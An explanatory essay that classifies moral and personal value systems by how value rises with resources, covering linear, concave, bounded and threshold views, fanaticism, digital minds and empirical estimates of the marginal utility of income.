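# Value systems classified by their returns to resources

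## What it means for value to rise with resources

Moral theories and personal ideals differ in what counts as good, and just as sharply in how much of it would be enough. One peaceful planet would nearly fulfil some people's hopes for the future. A utilitarian who wants as much happiness as possible could use every galaxy, while someone who expects the settlement of space to spread suffering may want most of it left empty. A view's returns to resources are how quickly value rises, by that view's own standard, as resources increase. Classifying views by these returns leaves aside what each one values. Resources here are the matter, energy, space and time that someone could put to use.

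How value rises with resources matters whenever people with different views have to divide something. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) compare three ways of dividing future wealth between humans and "super-beneficiaries", minds that turn resources into wellbeing with superhuman efficiency. Humans could get everything, the super-beneficiaries could get everything, or the super-beneficiaries could get 99.99% and humans the remaining 0.01%. For a total utilitarian, who adds up wellbeing wherever it occurs, the third division is about 99.99% as good as the second. Shulman and Bostrom think it may also be more than 90% as good as the first from an ordinary human standpoint, because future wealth could so far exceed today's. That figure is a judgement rather than a calculation, but a ten-thousandth of the galaxies within reach is still about two million galaxies.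 If a second utilitarian with a different idea of happiness took the humans' place, the compromise would no longer work, because each side would lose value in proportion to what it gave up, unless some single use of the resources suited both.

How much there is to divide depends on cosmology. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, distinguishes the observable universe from the affectable universe, the part that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach. Because space is expanding, humanity can never affect about 95% of the galaxies now in view, which leaves roughly 20 billion. Estimates of the number of stars in them differ by at least a factor of a hundred. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, use a figure of 10²², while Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, give 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰, assuming there are no other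 intelligent civilisations. Even the lowest figure is a billion billion times the one star humanity has now.

Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a future they call common-sense utopia. A hundred billion people are alive at any time, on Earth or beyond it as they choose, and all are wonderfully happy. They can do almost anything that harms no one, and can choose among many cultures and groups. Science advances without endangering the world, bargaining has replaced war, the Earth is a natural paradise again, and animals and non-biological beings suffer very little. Many people would consider this future about as good as possible. But it fits around one star, so its value on a linear view differs by many orders of magnitude from its value on a view with a low ceiling.

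### The shapes

A value function, V(R), gives the most value that a stock of resources R could produce by a given view's standard. It assumes the resources are put to their best use, whether or not anyone would actually use them that way.

Returns are linear when doubling the resources doubles the value, concave when each further unit adds less than the one before, and convex when each further unit adds more. Moorhouse and MacAskill use "sublinear" and "superlinear" for roughly the last two. If V is value and R is the share of all available resources, from 0 to 1, the simplest examples are V = R, V = √R and V = R². Bounded returns have a ceiling that value can't exceed, whatever the resources. Threshold-shaped returns jump or change slope at a particular level. For example, if a future counts as a success once everyone has some fixed minimum, and as a failure otherwise, the curve is a step.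 These categories overlap, since most bounded curves are also concave, at least near the ceiling, and a single step is bounded.

### Measuring value by gambles

The shapes of these curves are meaningful only if we can compare the sizes of differences in value. If all we know about someone's view is that more resources are better than fewer, then R, √R and R² represent that view equally well, because all three rank every pair of outcomes in the same order.

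The usual remedy comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who showed in the 1940s that a ranking of gambles contains the missing information. Take a person who ranks prospects, meaning sets of possible outcomes with a probability attached to each, and whose ranking meets four conditions:

- Completeness: for any two prospects, one is better or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
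- Continuity: if A is better than B and B better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing the same third prospect, in the same proportion, into both A and B never changes which of them is better.

There is then a function v such that one prospect is better than another exactly when its expected v, meaning its probability-weighted average of v, is higher.

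The theorem also provides a way to assign the numbers. In the Forethought essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill give extinction the value 0 and a "best feasible" future, one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, the value 1. The value of any other future F, written v(F), is the probability p at which getting F for certain seems exactly as good as a gamble that yields the best feasible future with probability p and extinction otherwise. Someone who would give up a guaranteed common-sense utopia for this gamble only if p were above 0.8 values that utopia at 0.8. On a linear view, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia.

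The choice of 0 and 1 is a convention. Multiplying v by a positive constant and adding another constant, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, does not change how the function ranks gambles, the ratios between differences in value, or the shape of the curve. It can, however, change comparisons between people. Shulman and Bostrom point out that the strength of a preference has meaning only relative to the same agent's other preferences, so comparing two agents requires a further assumption. If v is 0.7 for one party and 0.5 for another, we therefore know how far each has got towards its own best outcome, but not which has gained more.

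Some views are hard to treat this way. A person may hold that certain futures are not comparable, which violates completeness, or may reject the idea that a future can be good from no one's point of view in particular. Rules about conduct are less of an obstacle than they seem. Moorhouse and MacAskill allow that someone might judge a gamble better, and hope that it comes about, while thinking it very wrong to take such a risk on other people's behalf.

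### A sure half or a coin toss

A single choice can distinguish the shapes. The first option guarantees half of all resources, and the second is a fair coin toss for all or none of them. If V is 0 for nothing and 1 for everything, the toss is worth 0.5 on every view, so only the value of the guaranteed half varies.

| Returns | Example (R = share of everything) | Value of the sure half | Better option | Smallest sure share at least as good as the toss |
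|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concave | √R | 0.71 | Half | 25% |
| Linear | R | 0.50 | Equal | 50% |
| Convex | R² | 0.25 | Toss | 71% |
| Bounded, with a low ceiling | 1.01R / (R + 0.01) | 0.99 | Half | About 1% |
| Threshold at 10% | 0 below 10%, 1 from there on | 1 | Half | 10% |
| Threshold at 60% | 0 below 60%, 1 from there on | 0 | Toss | 60% |

The last column is probably the most useful for bargaining. Someone with the square-root view would take a guaranteed quarter as readily as the toss, while someone with the low ceiling would settle for a hundredth. The case for lotteries between rival parties starts with the convex row. People with the two threshold views would disagree completely about the toss, even though their curves have the same form. Knowing that a view has a threshold therefore helps little in predicting whether its holder will share, and the level of the threshold matters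 more.

### Diminishing value, caution and usefulness

Diminishing returns, rather than timidity, usually explain why people prefer a sure half of some wealth to a gamble for the whole. Bostrom and colleagues take most actors to have fairly rapidly diminishing marginal utility in wealth, which they say makes those actors averse to risking it. A second fortune adds less than the first, so staking the first on an even chance of winning the second lowers expected utility. They think power works similarly, and suggest that most people would rather be certain of power over one life, their own, than have a 10% chance of power over ten lives and a 90% chance of none. The expected number of lives is one either way, so the preference can be explained by the other nine lives adding less value than the first, without any dislike of risk as such.

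A person can also be averse to risk about value itself. Suppose someone thinks that a second ten billion galaxies of happy people would be exactly as good as the first ten billion, but still prefers a guaranteed ten billion to an even chance of twenty billion. If this preference meets the four conditions, the method will assign it a concave curve, and this person's choices among gambles will look the same as those of someone who thinks the second ten billion add less. (If the preference instead comes from a rule that gives the worst outcome extra weight just for being the worst, the ranking breaks independence and has no such curve.) One can object that the method has mislabelled a cautious person as a satiated one. If that person were offered a guaranteed half in place of a guaranteed whole, they would say that half of the good was gone, while the loss on the square-root curve would be 29%.

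The objection has some force, but it requires a way to measure goodness without gambles. A utilitarian can count equally happy lives, but beauty, freedom and holiness have no obvious unit. Gambles at least provide one test for all of them. The drawback is that a concave curve may partly reflect caution, and we can tell how much only from the holder's reasons.

Resources can also become less useful as means while the value of what they finally produce holds steady. As a fixed group of people gets wealthier, each addition to their wealth tends to do less for them. But if the number of people doubles along with the wealth, total value doubles too, on a view that counts every happy life equally. Since V(R) is the value of the best available use of resources, the diminishing returns from enriching a fixed group do not flatten the curve for anyone who also values adding happy people.

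Engineering can also affect how value rises with resources. Shulman and Bostrom discuss digital minds that could live through more subjective years per calendar year on faster hardware. The gains would be close to linear in spending at low speeds, but each further gain would cost more near the limits of technology. Moorhouse and MacAskill allow for effects like these even under total utilitarianism, their model of a linear view, but they expect returns to be roughly linear at very large scales, where one region of the universe is much like another.

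A single curve also doesn't show where and when the resources are, which may matter on some views. Location and timing make no difference on total views, as Bostrom and Shulman (2023) observe in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, so whatever influence those views are given could be mostly over faraway galaxies in the distant future. That would leave nearby resources in the near future to people who care about the difference.

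### Shape depends on range

Any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough stretch. For example, a bounded view might set value at V = S / (S + 1) for S stars, so that a common-sense utopia using one star gets halfway to the ceiling. Value very nearly doubles when resources rise from one thousandth to two thousandths of a star, and someone who saw only that stretch would call the view linear. On the same curve, value rises by about two parts in a trillion between one galaxy and 20 billion galaxies.

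A bounded view can also be almost linear in practice if its ceiling is high enough. Suppose getting halfway to the ceiling would take a thousand times the resources of the affectable universe. Half of the affectable universe would then yield just over 50% of the value that all of it would yield. Moorhouse and MacAskill use this point to argue that many bounded views, including some that cap the value of the whole cosmos, are as demanding as unbounded ones.

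A concave curve can be unbounded. The standard example is the logarithm, on which every doubling of resources adds the same amount of value. If V = log(1 + S) and 10²² stars are available, common-sense utopia around one star gets about 1.4% of the achievable value. Getting half takes a hundred billion stars, which is less than an average galaxy's worth on that count, and getting nine-tenths takes around 0.6% of all the stars. So a small share of resources can provide most of the achievable value on an unbounded view, even though a bounded view can require almost all of them.

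Bounded and unbounded views differ on gambles whose prizes can be arbitrarily large. On any unbounded view, including the logarithmic one, a large enough prize justifies giving up a guaranteed good for a tiny chance of winning it. Moorhouse and MacAskill set unbounded concave views aside partly because they think these views share this problem with linear views and also have almost all the problems of bounded ones. That is a reason to doubt that unbounded concave views are correct, but people may still hold them, and a finite universe limits how large the prizes can be.

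### Satiable and hungry

A bargainer therefore wants to know how large a share of the available resources will bring a view close to its best achievable outcome. The vocabulary comes from Bostrom's *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification* (2014), which is about giving a superintelligent AI acceptable goals when the ideal ones prove too hard to specify. Bostrom calls some parts of human values "highly resource-satiable", citing a 2010 manuscript by Shulman. He contrasts these with theories such as hedonistic utilitarianism, on which one more happy mind adds the same value whether 10 or 10 billion happy minds already exist. He calls these theories insatiable; "resource-hungry" means much the same thing.

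A satiable view gets almost all the value it can from a small share of the available resources, while a resource-hungry view loses much of its achievable value unless it controls most of them. Concavity alone does not make a view satiable: with 1% of everything, the square-root view in the table gets only a tenth of its achievable value. Whether a view is satiable also depends on how much is available. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the affectable universe is over a billion times larger than they had thought. A person content with one galaxy would have gone from needing more or less the whole known universe to needing a twenty-billionth of it, without any change in their values.

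Bostrom gives the example of a paperclip-making AI that controls 10¹¹ galaxies and also has a modest second goal. Distant AIs can help fulfil that goal in exchange for influence over what it does, and it gives up 10⁹ galaxies in the trade. Suppose the other AIs capture only 1% of the surplus, only 1% of them have any human-friendly values, and those values have only 1% of the influence within that group. A thousand galaxies would still be used to benefit humans. That is a hundred-millionth of the total, which is close to worthless on a linear view but could almost fully satisfy a satiable one.

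Bostrom and colleagues conclude that, in a very rich future, ensuring that generosity does not fall to zero matters more than raising its average level. It makes little difference whether a poor state gives away 0.1% of its income or nothing. But if a state were so rich that 0.1% could give everyone in the world an excellent life, that first 0.1% would be crucial, and the step from 1% to 10% might hardly matter. They add that this holds only if the values that benefit compete with the dominant ones solely for resources and meet no direct opposition, since greater wealth does not make room for something that the powerful want to prevent.

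## Total utilitarianism and other linear views

On the total view, the value of an outcome is the sum of the wellbeing in it. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, write this as V = Σ n(w) × w, where n(w) is the number of people at each level of wellbeing w. The sum equals average wellbeing times the number of people, so doubling the population doubles the value if the average stays the same.

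The argument for linearity extends from people to resources. Suppose the best use of r units of matter and energy produces an amount of wellbeing v. Another r units can hold an exact copy, which adds another v, so doubling the resources at least doubles the value. The value would more than double only if the two blocks of resources could achieve something together that neither could achieve alone. Without such gains, R units yield about (v/r) × R, which is a straight line whose slope is the value per unit of the best arrangement.

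In practice, returns might not be linear at smaller scales, where a growing civilisation can gain from specialisation and trade. Moorhouse and MacAskill also mention that a classical utilitarian might prefer to spend resources on raising the chance of infinite value, or on trading with civilisations elsewhere, but they do not work out what the returns would then be.

### Separability

The copying argument needs a premise called separability. A view is separable if, for any populations X, Y and Z, X together with Z is better than Y together with Z exactly when X is better than Y. Z exists either way, so we can ignore it when comparing X and Y. On a separable view, events in Andromeda don't affect how much good a flourishing Milky Way contributes.

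Average utilitarians, who rank outcomes by average wellbeing, reject this. Tarsney and Thomas imagine ten billion people with wellbeing 1. We could raise all of them to 2, or add n new people with wellbeing 1.5. On the total view, the first option adds ten billion units and the second adds 1.5n, so the second is better if n is more than about 6.7 billion. On the average view, raising everyone to 2 is better however large n is, because adding people with wellbeing 1.5 always leaves the average below 1.5.

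Even so, Tarsney and Thomas prove that average utilitarianism comes to agree with a linear view if enough people exist regardless of what we do. If N people already exist with average wellbeing a, adding m people with average wellbeing w changes the overall average by m(w − a)/(N + m). When m is tiny compared with N, doubling m almost doubles the change. They argue that past humans, animals and perhaps aliens make N much larger than the present human population. But for a civilisation spread over 20 billion galaxies, N would have to be far larger than that for the approximation to hold.

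A separable view can give some gains in wellbeing more weight than others. Prioritarians think a gain matters more the worse off its recipient is, so they apply a concave function to each person's wellbeing before adding up the results. Each further gain to the same person therefore adds less value, but because the function is applied to each person separately, a second copy of a galaxy still doubles the total.

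### Critical-level views

The total view implies that for any population of very happy people, some larger population whose lives are barely worth living is better. Derek Parfit named this the Repugnant Conclusion. Critical-level views avoid it by subtracting a constant c from each person's wellbeing before summing them, so a new life improves the world only if its wellbeing is above c.

These views are also linear at scale, but they can favour a very different use of the same resources. Suppose one block of resources could support any of three populations, and c is 8.

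| Use of one block | Value on the total view | Value with a critical level of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 lives at wellbeing 2 | 20,000 | −60,000 |
| 1,000 lives at wellbeing 10 | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| 100 lives at wellbeing 60 | 6,000 | 5,200 |

With twice as many blocks, every number doubles. The option that the total view ranks highest is therefore disastrous on the critical-level view, and it gets worse as it spreads. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of a future full of happy but very short-lived beings, which could be worse than nothing on a critical-level view.

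Critical levels have their own drawback. If we had to add either 100 people in misery at wellbeing −20 or the 10,000 mildly happy people in the table, the first group would contribute −2,800 and the second −60,000, so adding the miserable people would count as better. Tarsney and Thomas consider this kind of result arguably worse than the Repugnant Conclusion.

### Counting every life equally

The main argument for linear views starts from impartiality. If two people have equally good lives, it is hard to see why one life should add less value because it is lived in another galaxy or a million years later. Wilkinson (2020), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, holds that an additional identical life is always worth the same, however many lives already exist. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, report an almost universal consensus among moral philosophers against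 pure time preference, the practice of giving a benefit less weight only because it comes later. Economists are more divided. In a survey of academic specialists in discounting, 38% shared the philosophers' position.

An impartial view need not be linear. Average utilitarians and people who put a ceiling on the value of total wellbeing are impartial, since they don't care who has which level of wellbeing. They differ from total utilitarians only in holding that a life's contribution depends on how many other lives there are and how well those go.

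The best argument against nonlinear views is that they make remote facts matter too much. On the average view, whether it is good to create a new person can depend on how well people lived in ancient Egypt. Capping the value of the whole universe has similar effects. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, find it implausible that greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of very poor people could have only trivial value because things went well in distant galaxies long ago. The case for linearity is therefore strongest for goods like relief from poverty, whose importance seems to depend only on the people who receive them. It is weaker for a good like variety, because an exact copy of a galaxy adds no variety.

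### One part in 20 billion

If a civilisation made the Milky Way perfect and nobody put the other affectable galaxies to good use, it would achieve one 20-billionth of the value a total utilitarian thinks possible. That would still be enormously good in absolute terms. Greaves and MacAskill use an estimate of 10³⁶ future lives for a biological civilisation spread across the Milky Way, compared with 10¹⁴ if humanity stays on Earth and lasts about as long as a typical mammalian species.

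On a linear view, if the alternative were certain extinction, a one-in-20-billion chance of the best possible future would be worth as much as a guaranteed perfect Milky Way. A mistake that put 1% of the galaxies permanently out of reach would be as bad as losing 200 million perfect Milky Ways.

### What the resources are used for

On a linear view, a civilisation that controlled every galaxy could still miss much of the achievable value if it used them inefficiently. The share of achievable value it gets is the share of all resources it uses multiplied by its efficiency relative to the best arrangement. With 80% of all resources and 60% of the best efficiency, it would get 48% of the achievable value. On a view with a low ceiling, a civilisation could make up for inefficiency by using more resources, but on a linear view it can't do this once it has run out of galaxies.

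Moorhouse and MacAskill expect efficiency to be very low unless someone deliberately aims for the best use. Because regions contribute independently, some arrangement of matter produces the most value per unit of resources, and the best future repeats it as often as possible. This arrangement could be a planet that lasts for an epoch, or a brief experience of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. Carl Shulman calls the version that suits a hedonistic utilitarian "hedonium". The number of possible arrangements is astronomical, and Moorhouse and MacAskill think value per unit of resources is probably fat-tailed across them, so a few are far better than almost all the others.

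Wealth, city sizes and scientific citations have fat tails, and the same may be true of experiences. Dostoevsky wrote that one could give up ten years of life for a few seconds of the bliss he felt with his epilepsy. In a preliminary survey, over half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense.

They also give a toy model in which value is the product of several independent factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each a random number between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future scores about 0.03 and a future at the 99.9th percentile scores 0.48. A future at the 75th percentile scores 0.034, about 7% of the 99.9th-percentile score.

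The evidence from experiences is thin. Moorhouse and MacAskill themselves doubt that Dostoevsky would have made the trade, and a factor of two between someone's two most intense experiences is modest. Wealth and cities may have fat tails because success attracts success, which needn't apply to arrangements of matter. Their argument from uncertainty is more convincing. If we don't know whether the distribution has a fat tail, we should average over the possibilities, and that average has a fat tail. It would also be a coincidence if uses that people chose for other reasons came within a factor of two of the best one.

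### Digital minds and the utility monster

The most concrete candidates for a much better use of resources are the "super-beneficiaries" that Shulman and Bostrom describe. In one of their illustrations, the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life. If each month of life were equally good, humans spread over the whole affectable universe would achieve less than 1% of what digital minds could. Greaves and MacAskill use a more extreme estimate of 10⁴⁵ lives in the Milky Way if digital life is possible, a billion times the biological figure.

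Digital minds might also have better lives than humans do. Boredom and tolerance limit human pleasure, and Shulman and Bostrom suggest that evolution made our worst pains stronger than our best pleasures. An animal can lose all its chances to reproduce by staying in a fire for a few moments, but no single meal improves those chances nearly as much. Engineers could design minds without that imbalance. If wellbeing consists in getting what one wants, they could also give minds desires that are trivially easy to satisfy, such as the desire for there to be at least fourteen stars. This assumes that digital minds can have wellbeing.

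The idea of these minds goes back to the utility monster, which the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced in 1974 as an objection to utilitarianism. Nozick's monsters "get enormously greater sums of utility from any sacrifice of others" than the others lose, so maximising total utility seems to require sacrificing everyone to them. *A Bestiary of Utility Monsters* (Barta 2021) describes the original monster as a person with a steep, linear utility function. Ordinary people benefit less and less from additional goods, but the monster's gain from each one stays constant and is always larger than anyone else's.

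Parfit replied that we cannot imagine a life millions of times as good as that of the luckiest person we know. But he also saw that a large enough population produces similar results, and there is no conceptual limit on its size. Barta objects that a merely possible monster is still a problem for the theory, and that people may one day be able to build one. Rejecting utilitarianism doesn't completely remove the problem. Shulman and Bostrom point out that even if nobody may violate human rights for the sake of digital minds, those minds could have stronger claims than humans to public aid and natural resources.

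### The fanaticism objection

Linear views also favour extreme gambles. Common-sense utopia fits around one of roughly 10²² stars, so on a linear view it has at most about 10⁻²² of the value of the best future. A gamble with a 0.001% chance of the best future and a 99.999% chance of extinction has an expected value of 10⁻⁵ of the best future's value, about 10¹⁷ times that of common-sense utopia. To many people, preferring this gamble to a guaranteed utopia seems fanatical.

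Someone who ranks outcomes linearly can still refuse to take the gamble on other people's behalf. Refusing makes the view safer, but it doesn't answer the objection, because they would still have to hope that the gamble happened.

A more direct reply is that intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. Wilkinson cites experiments in which people treated a 1% risk as if it were zero, including one in which subjects would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. Greaves and MacAskill add that nobody considers it fanatical to wear a helmet on a 35-mile bicycle ride, where the risk of death is about one in a million. But a helmet costs very little, while taking the gamble means giving up a flourishing world. The example shows that small probabilities can matter, but not how much we should give up for them. The gamble's 99.999% chance of extinction is also not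 especially hard to grasp.

The most serious defence of linear views is that the alternatives are worse. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a 99.9% chance of ten years, then keeps offering trades that each multiply the prize by ten and the probability by 0.999. Each trade looks like a good deal, but after 50,000 of them the chance of getting anything is below one in 10²¹. We must therefore accept the final ticket ("recklessness"), refuse some trade however much larger the prize becomes ("timidity"), or deny that "better than" is transitive. Views that place an upper bound on value are timid in this sense.

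Timidity leads back to the trouble with remote facts. Take two options:

- Option B produces n lives in either of two situations, which have probabilities p and q.
- Option C produces n + N lives in the first situation and none in the second.

On any timid theory about creating lives, C is in some cases no better than B, even though p is over a trillion times q and N is a trillion times n. Suppose that the n lives in the first situation are in another galaxy and would exist whatever we did. We are then choosing between creating n lives with probability q and creating a trillion times as many with over a trillion times the probability. The timid theory still doesn't rank the second option higher.

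Some philosophers would keep value linear in the number of lives and change the rule for handling risk. The simplest proposal is to ignore very small probabilities. But Beckstead and Thomas observe that if the cutoff is 0.001%, a 0.0011% chance of a large enough prize will still be better than any guaranteed good, which is hardly less objectionable. *Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney 2018) instead uses stochastic dominance, which ranks one prospect above another if the first gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value and a higher chance of reaching some. On its own, this rule ranks neither the gamble nor the guaranteed utopia above the other, because the utopia has a higher chance of a good outcome and the gamble has a higher chance of a vast one.

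Recklessness has problems of its own. In the St Petersburg gamble, there is a 1/2 chance of 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on without end. Its expected value is infinite, so it is better than every prize it could yield, and anyone who played it would want to swap their winnings for another go. Beckstead and Thomas also show that, on weak further assumptions, a reckless person must prefer any chance of an infinite good, however small, to any guaranteed finite good.

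A total utilitarian could avoid both problems by capping value at, say, a million times what the affectable universe could produce. Value would still be almost linear in the resources within our reach, and the 0.001% gamble would still be better than common-sense utopia.

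## Ordinary human preferences

People's wishes for their own lives usually have returns that diminish much faster than those of a utilitarian's concern for everyone. An extra $1,000 a year can change what a poor family eats, while a rich family may not notice it. Daniel Bernoulli, who introduced the mathematical idea of utility in 1738, assumed that utility rises with the logarithm of income. Under that assumption, an extra dollar adds ten times as much utility for someone on $10,000 a year as for someone on $100,000.

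Kahneman and Deaton (2010), in *High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being*, connect the logarithm with Weber's law, under which people judge changes in loudness or brightness by percentage rather than absolute amount. Money may work the same way. A $100 raise means more to someone on the minimum wage than to a financial executive, but a doubling of income might mean about as much to both.

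### A formula with a possible ceiling

Economists often use a family of curves that includes Bernoulli's logarithm:

u(c) = (c^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η)

Here c is consumption, and η (eta) sets how sharply the curve bends. One more unit of consumption adds about c^(−η) in value, so when consumption rises by 1%, the value of a further unit falls by about η%. This percentage is the same for rich and poor, which is why economists call it the constant-elasticity formula. Returns are linear if η is 0. If η is 1, the formula divides zero by zero, but the curve approaches log c as η approaches 1.

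If we set present consumption to 1, u is 0 today and measures gains over the present. When η is greater than 1, c^(1−η) shrinks towards zero as consumption grows, so u cannot exceed 1/(η − 1). When η is 1 or less, u has no upper bound.

| Consumption (present = 1) | Gain at η = 0.9 | Gain at η = 1 (logarithm) | Gain at η = 1.26 | Share of the ceiling at η = 1.26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 45% |
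| 1,000 | 10.0 | 6.9 | 3.2 | 83% |
| 1 million | 29.8 | 13.8 | 3.74 | 97% |
| 1 billion | 69.4 | 20.7 | 3.83 | 99.5% |
| Unlimited | No ceiling | No ceiling | 3.85 | 100% |

Under logarithmic utility (η = 1), every tenfold rise adds 2.3, however rich the person already is. At η = 1.26, all the tenfold rises after the first three add only about 0.64 combined. A difference of 0.26 in η therefore determines whether more money could, in principle, always matter a lot to someone.

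The difference between η = 1.26 and logarithmic utility (η = 1) also has a large effect on how gambles are valued. Suppose a coin toss would either leave someone's consumption unchanged or multiply it by some huge number. At η = 1.26, a guaranteed fifteenfold rise is better than the toss, however large that number is. With logarithmic utility, a toss for a billionfold rise is as good as a guaranteed rise of about 32,000-fold, and a larger prize would take a larger guaranteed rise to match.

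The ceiling matters less when people are dividing resources. Suppose nobody could ever consume more than a trillion times as much as today. Someone who got a thousandth of that maximum would have 99.6% of the achievable gain in utility at η = 1.26, 75% with logarithmic utility and 47% at η = 0.9.

The formula is less believable when consumption is near zero. When η is 1 or more, u falls without limit as consumption approaches zero, so no prize could justify even a tiny risk of having nothing. But people do take small risks of death for modest benefits.

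### Estimates of η

Layard, Mayraz and Nickell (2007), in *The Marginal Utility of Income*, estimated η from people's reports of their own happiness. They combined six surveys, with about 212,000 observations from over 50 countries between 1972 and 2005. Most of the surveys asked people to rate their happiness or life satisfaction on a numerical scale, such as 0 to 10. They limited the analysis to people aged 30 to 55, whose income in any one year is a fairly good guide to their long-run income, and left out extreme incomes. They adjusted for sex, age, education, marital status, employment and country, then found the value of η that best fitted the answers.

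The six estimates were between 1.19 and 1.34. The combined estimate was 1.26, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.16 to 1.37. Estimates were similar for men and women, for younger and older people, and for different levels of education. Two of the surveys followed the same people for years, and changes in one person's income showed much the same pattern as income differences between people.

The interval excludes the logarithm (η = 1), but four of the six surveys do not exclude it on their own. The interval also leaves the height of the ceiling quite uncertain. At η = 1.16 the ceiling is 6.25, and a thousandfold rise reaches 67% of it. At η = 1.37 the ceiling is 2.7, and the same rise reaches 92% of it.

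Part of the bend could come from the questionnaire. In one experiment, people rated the lengths of noises from 1 to 7. Their ratings rose less than in proportion to the lengths, but were roughly proportional when the scale had no upper limit. Happiness scales have an upper limit too. Layard and colleagues found that individuals' answers varied less from year to year near the top of the scale, which suggests that each step there represents a larger difference in wellbeing. Correcting for this lowered η only slightly, to 1.24.

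Estimates from people's choices vary far more. Contestants on game shows behave almost as if η were 0, while insurance purchases have implied values above 10. At η = 10, doubling consumption would bring someone 99.8% of the way to the ceiling. If gambles are supposed to determine the shape of a value function, these choices are arguably the more relevant evidence, but the range is too wide to be of much use. Layard and colleagues prefer reported happiness because people often predict badly how much they will enjoy something. That is a good reason for a government to use their figure when setting taxes. In a negotiation, though, people act on what they expect to enjoy, even if they are wrong.

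### Does happiness stop rising?

A constant η assumes that every rise in income helps at least a little. Kahneman and Deaton found evidence against this for one kind of wellbeing. They used more than 450,000 responses to a Gallup survey of Americans in 2008 and 2009. Respondents rated their lives on a ladder from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best. They also said whether they had felt emotions such as enjoyment, worry and sadness the day before.

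Ratings on the ladder kept rising with the logarithm of income, well past $120,000 a year. Emotional wellbeing rose only up to about $75,000. People earning $90,000 to $120,000 had almost the same average emotional wellbeing as those earning more. Kahneman and Deaton suggested that beyond some point, more income no longer helps people do what matters most to their emotional wellbeing, such as spending time with people they like and avoiding pain.

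*Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year* (Killingsworth, 2021) found no such plateau. It used about 1.7 million reports from 33,391 employed American adults, who were prompted by phone at random moments to rate how they felt on a continuous scale from "very bad" to "very good". Average happiness rose linearly with the logarithm of income, with a slope of 0.109 up to $80,000 and 0.110 above it. In terms of the formula, η was about 1, so there was no ceiling either.

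The yes-or-no questions probably explain much of the disagreement. In the studies that found a plateau, over 70% of responses from even the poorest group gave the highest possible answer on positive feelings, so richer people had little room to score higher. On Killingsworth's scale, only 5.5% of responses were at the maximum. His sample was not representative, but its incomes closely matched the census distribution, and life satisfaction rose with income as it does in representative surveys.

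Kahneman and Killingsworth then reanalysed the phone data together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as facilitator. *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023) compared people from different income groups who had the same happiness rank within their group. Among the least happy 15%, happiness rose with income up to $100,000 but barely rose beyond that. The researchers suggested that the remaining misery came from causes such as bereavement and clinical depression, which money does little to relieve. In the middle of the distribution, happiness kept rising with the logarithm of income. Among the happiest people, it rose faster above $100,000 than below.

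In this last result, the happiest people's happiness accelerated relative to the logarithm of income, which doesn't mean that they have convex returns. On a steeper logarithmic line, each extra dollar still adds less than the one before, except possibly where the steeper line begins.

Two letters in 2024 questioned the joint analysis. In *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, Arslan (2024) objected that the three researchers took the $100,000 threshold from the earlier study instead of estimating it from the phone data. Their method also allowed happiness to jump at that income. In *Inappropriate causal assumptions underlie Killingsworth, Kahneman, and Mellers' conclusions*, Rohrer and Wenz (2024) pointed out that the unhappiest people at $50,000 and the unhappiest at $200,000 are different people. To conclude that more money would not help the first group, we would have to assume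 that income causes the differences and that people would keep roughly the same rank in happiness as they got richer.

Lotteries provide better evidence about causes, because chance decides who gets the money. Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2018), in *Long-run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-being*, surveyed Swedish lottery players and compared winners of large prizes with similar players. The winners were more satisfied with their lives for over a decade, and the effect showed no sign of fading. The effects on happiness and mental health were significantly smaller. These results fit the old distinction between evaluating one's life and feeling good day to day, but they don't support a complete plateau in either.

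*Money Does Not Always Buy Happiness, but Are Richer People Less Happy*, a 2022 paper, cites studies of the American Time Use Survey that found no relationship between income and daily happiness. The relationship is weak even in the phone data, where median happiness at household incomes of $15,000 and $250,000 differed by about five points on a 100-point scale.

According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can money buy happiness for millionaires*, Killingsworth later compared life satisfaction in his American sample with earlier surveys of millionaires and of people on the Forbes list of the 400 richest Americans. Low earners averaged just above 4 on a 7-point scale, and the wealthiest groups were close to 6. The gap between the wealthy and middle earners was nearly three times the gap between middle and low earners. BNN Bloomberg's *You can never have too much money, happiness researcher finds*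 (2024) reports that the wealthy were significantly happier than people earning more than $500,000 a year.

These gaps are hard to fit to a curve with η = 1.26. Suppose low earners have a quarter of the middle income. Even unlimited wealth would then put someone above the middle by only 2.3 times the gap between low and middle earners. On a logarithmic curve, a gap three times as large requires 64 times the middle income, which many very rich people have. However, the wealthy respondents came from different surveys, and Killingsworth's study doesn't show that money made them happier, so the comparison weakens the case for a low ceiling but doesn't settle it.

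Evidence that happiness never stops rising with income also doesn't rule out a ceiling. *Income raises human well-being indefinitely, but age consistently slashes it*, a worldwide study from 2023, found that extra income contributed most to people's evaluations of their lives at about $665 a year, and contributed less at higher incomes but always something. A curve with η = 1.26 also rises forever, by smaller and smaller amounts, but never passes 3.85.

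### How much money an ideal life takes

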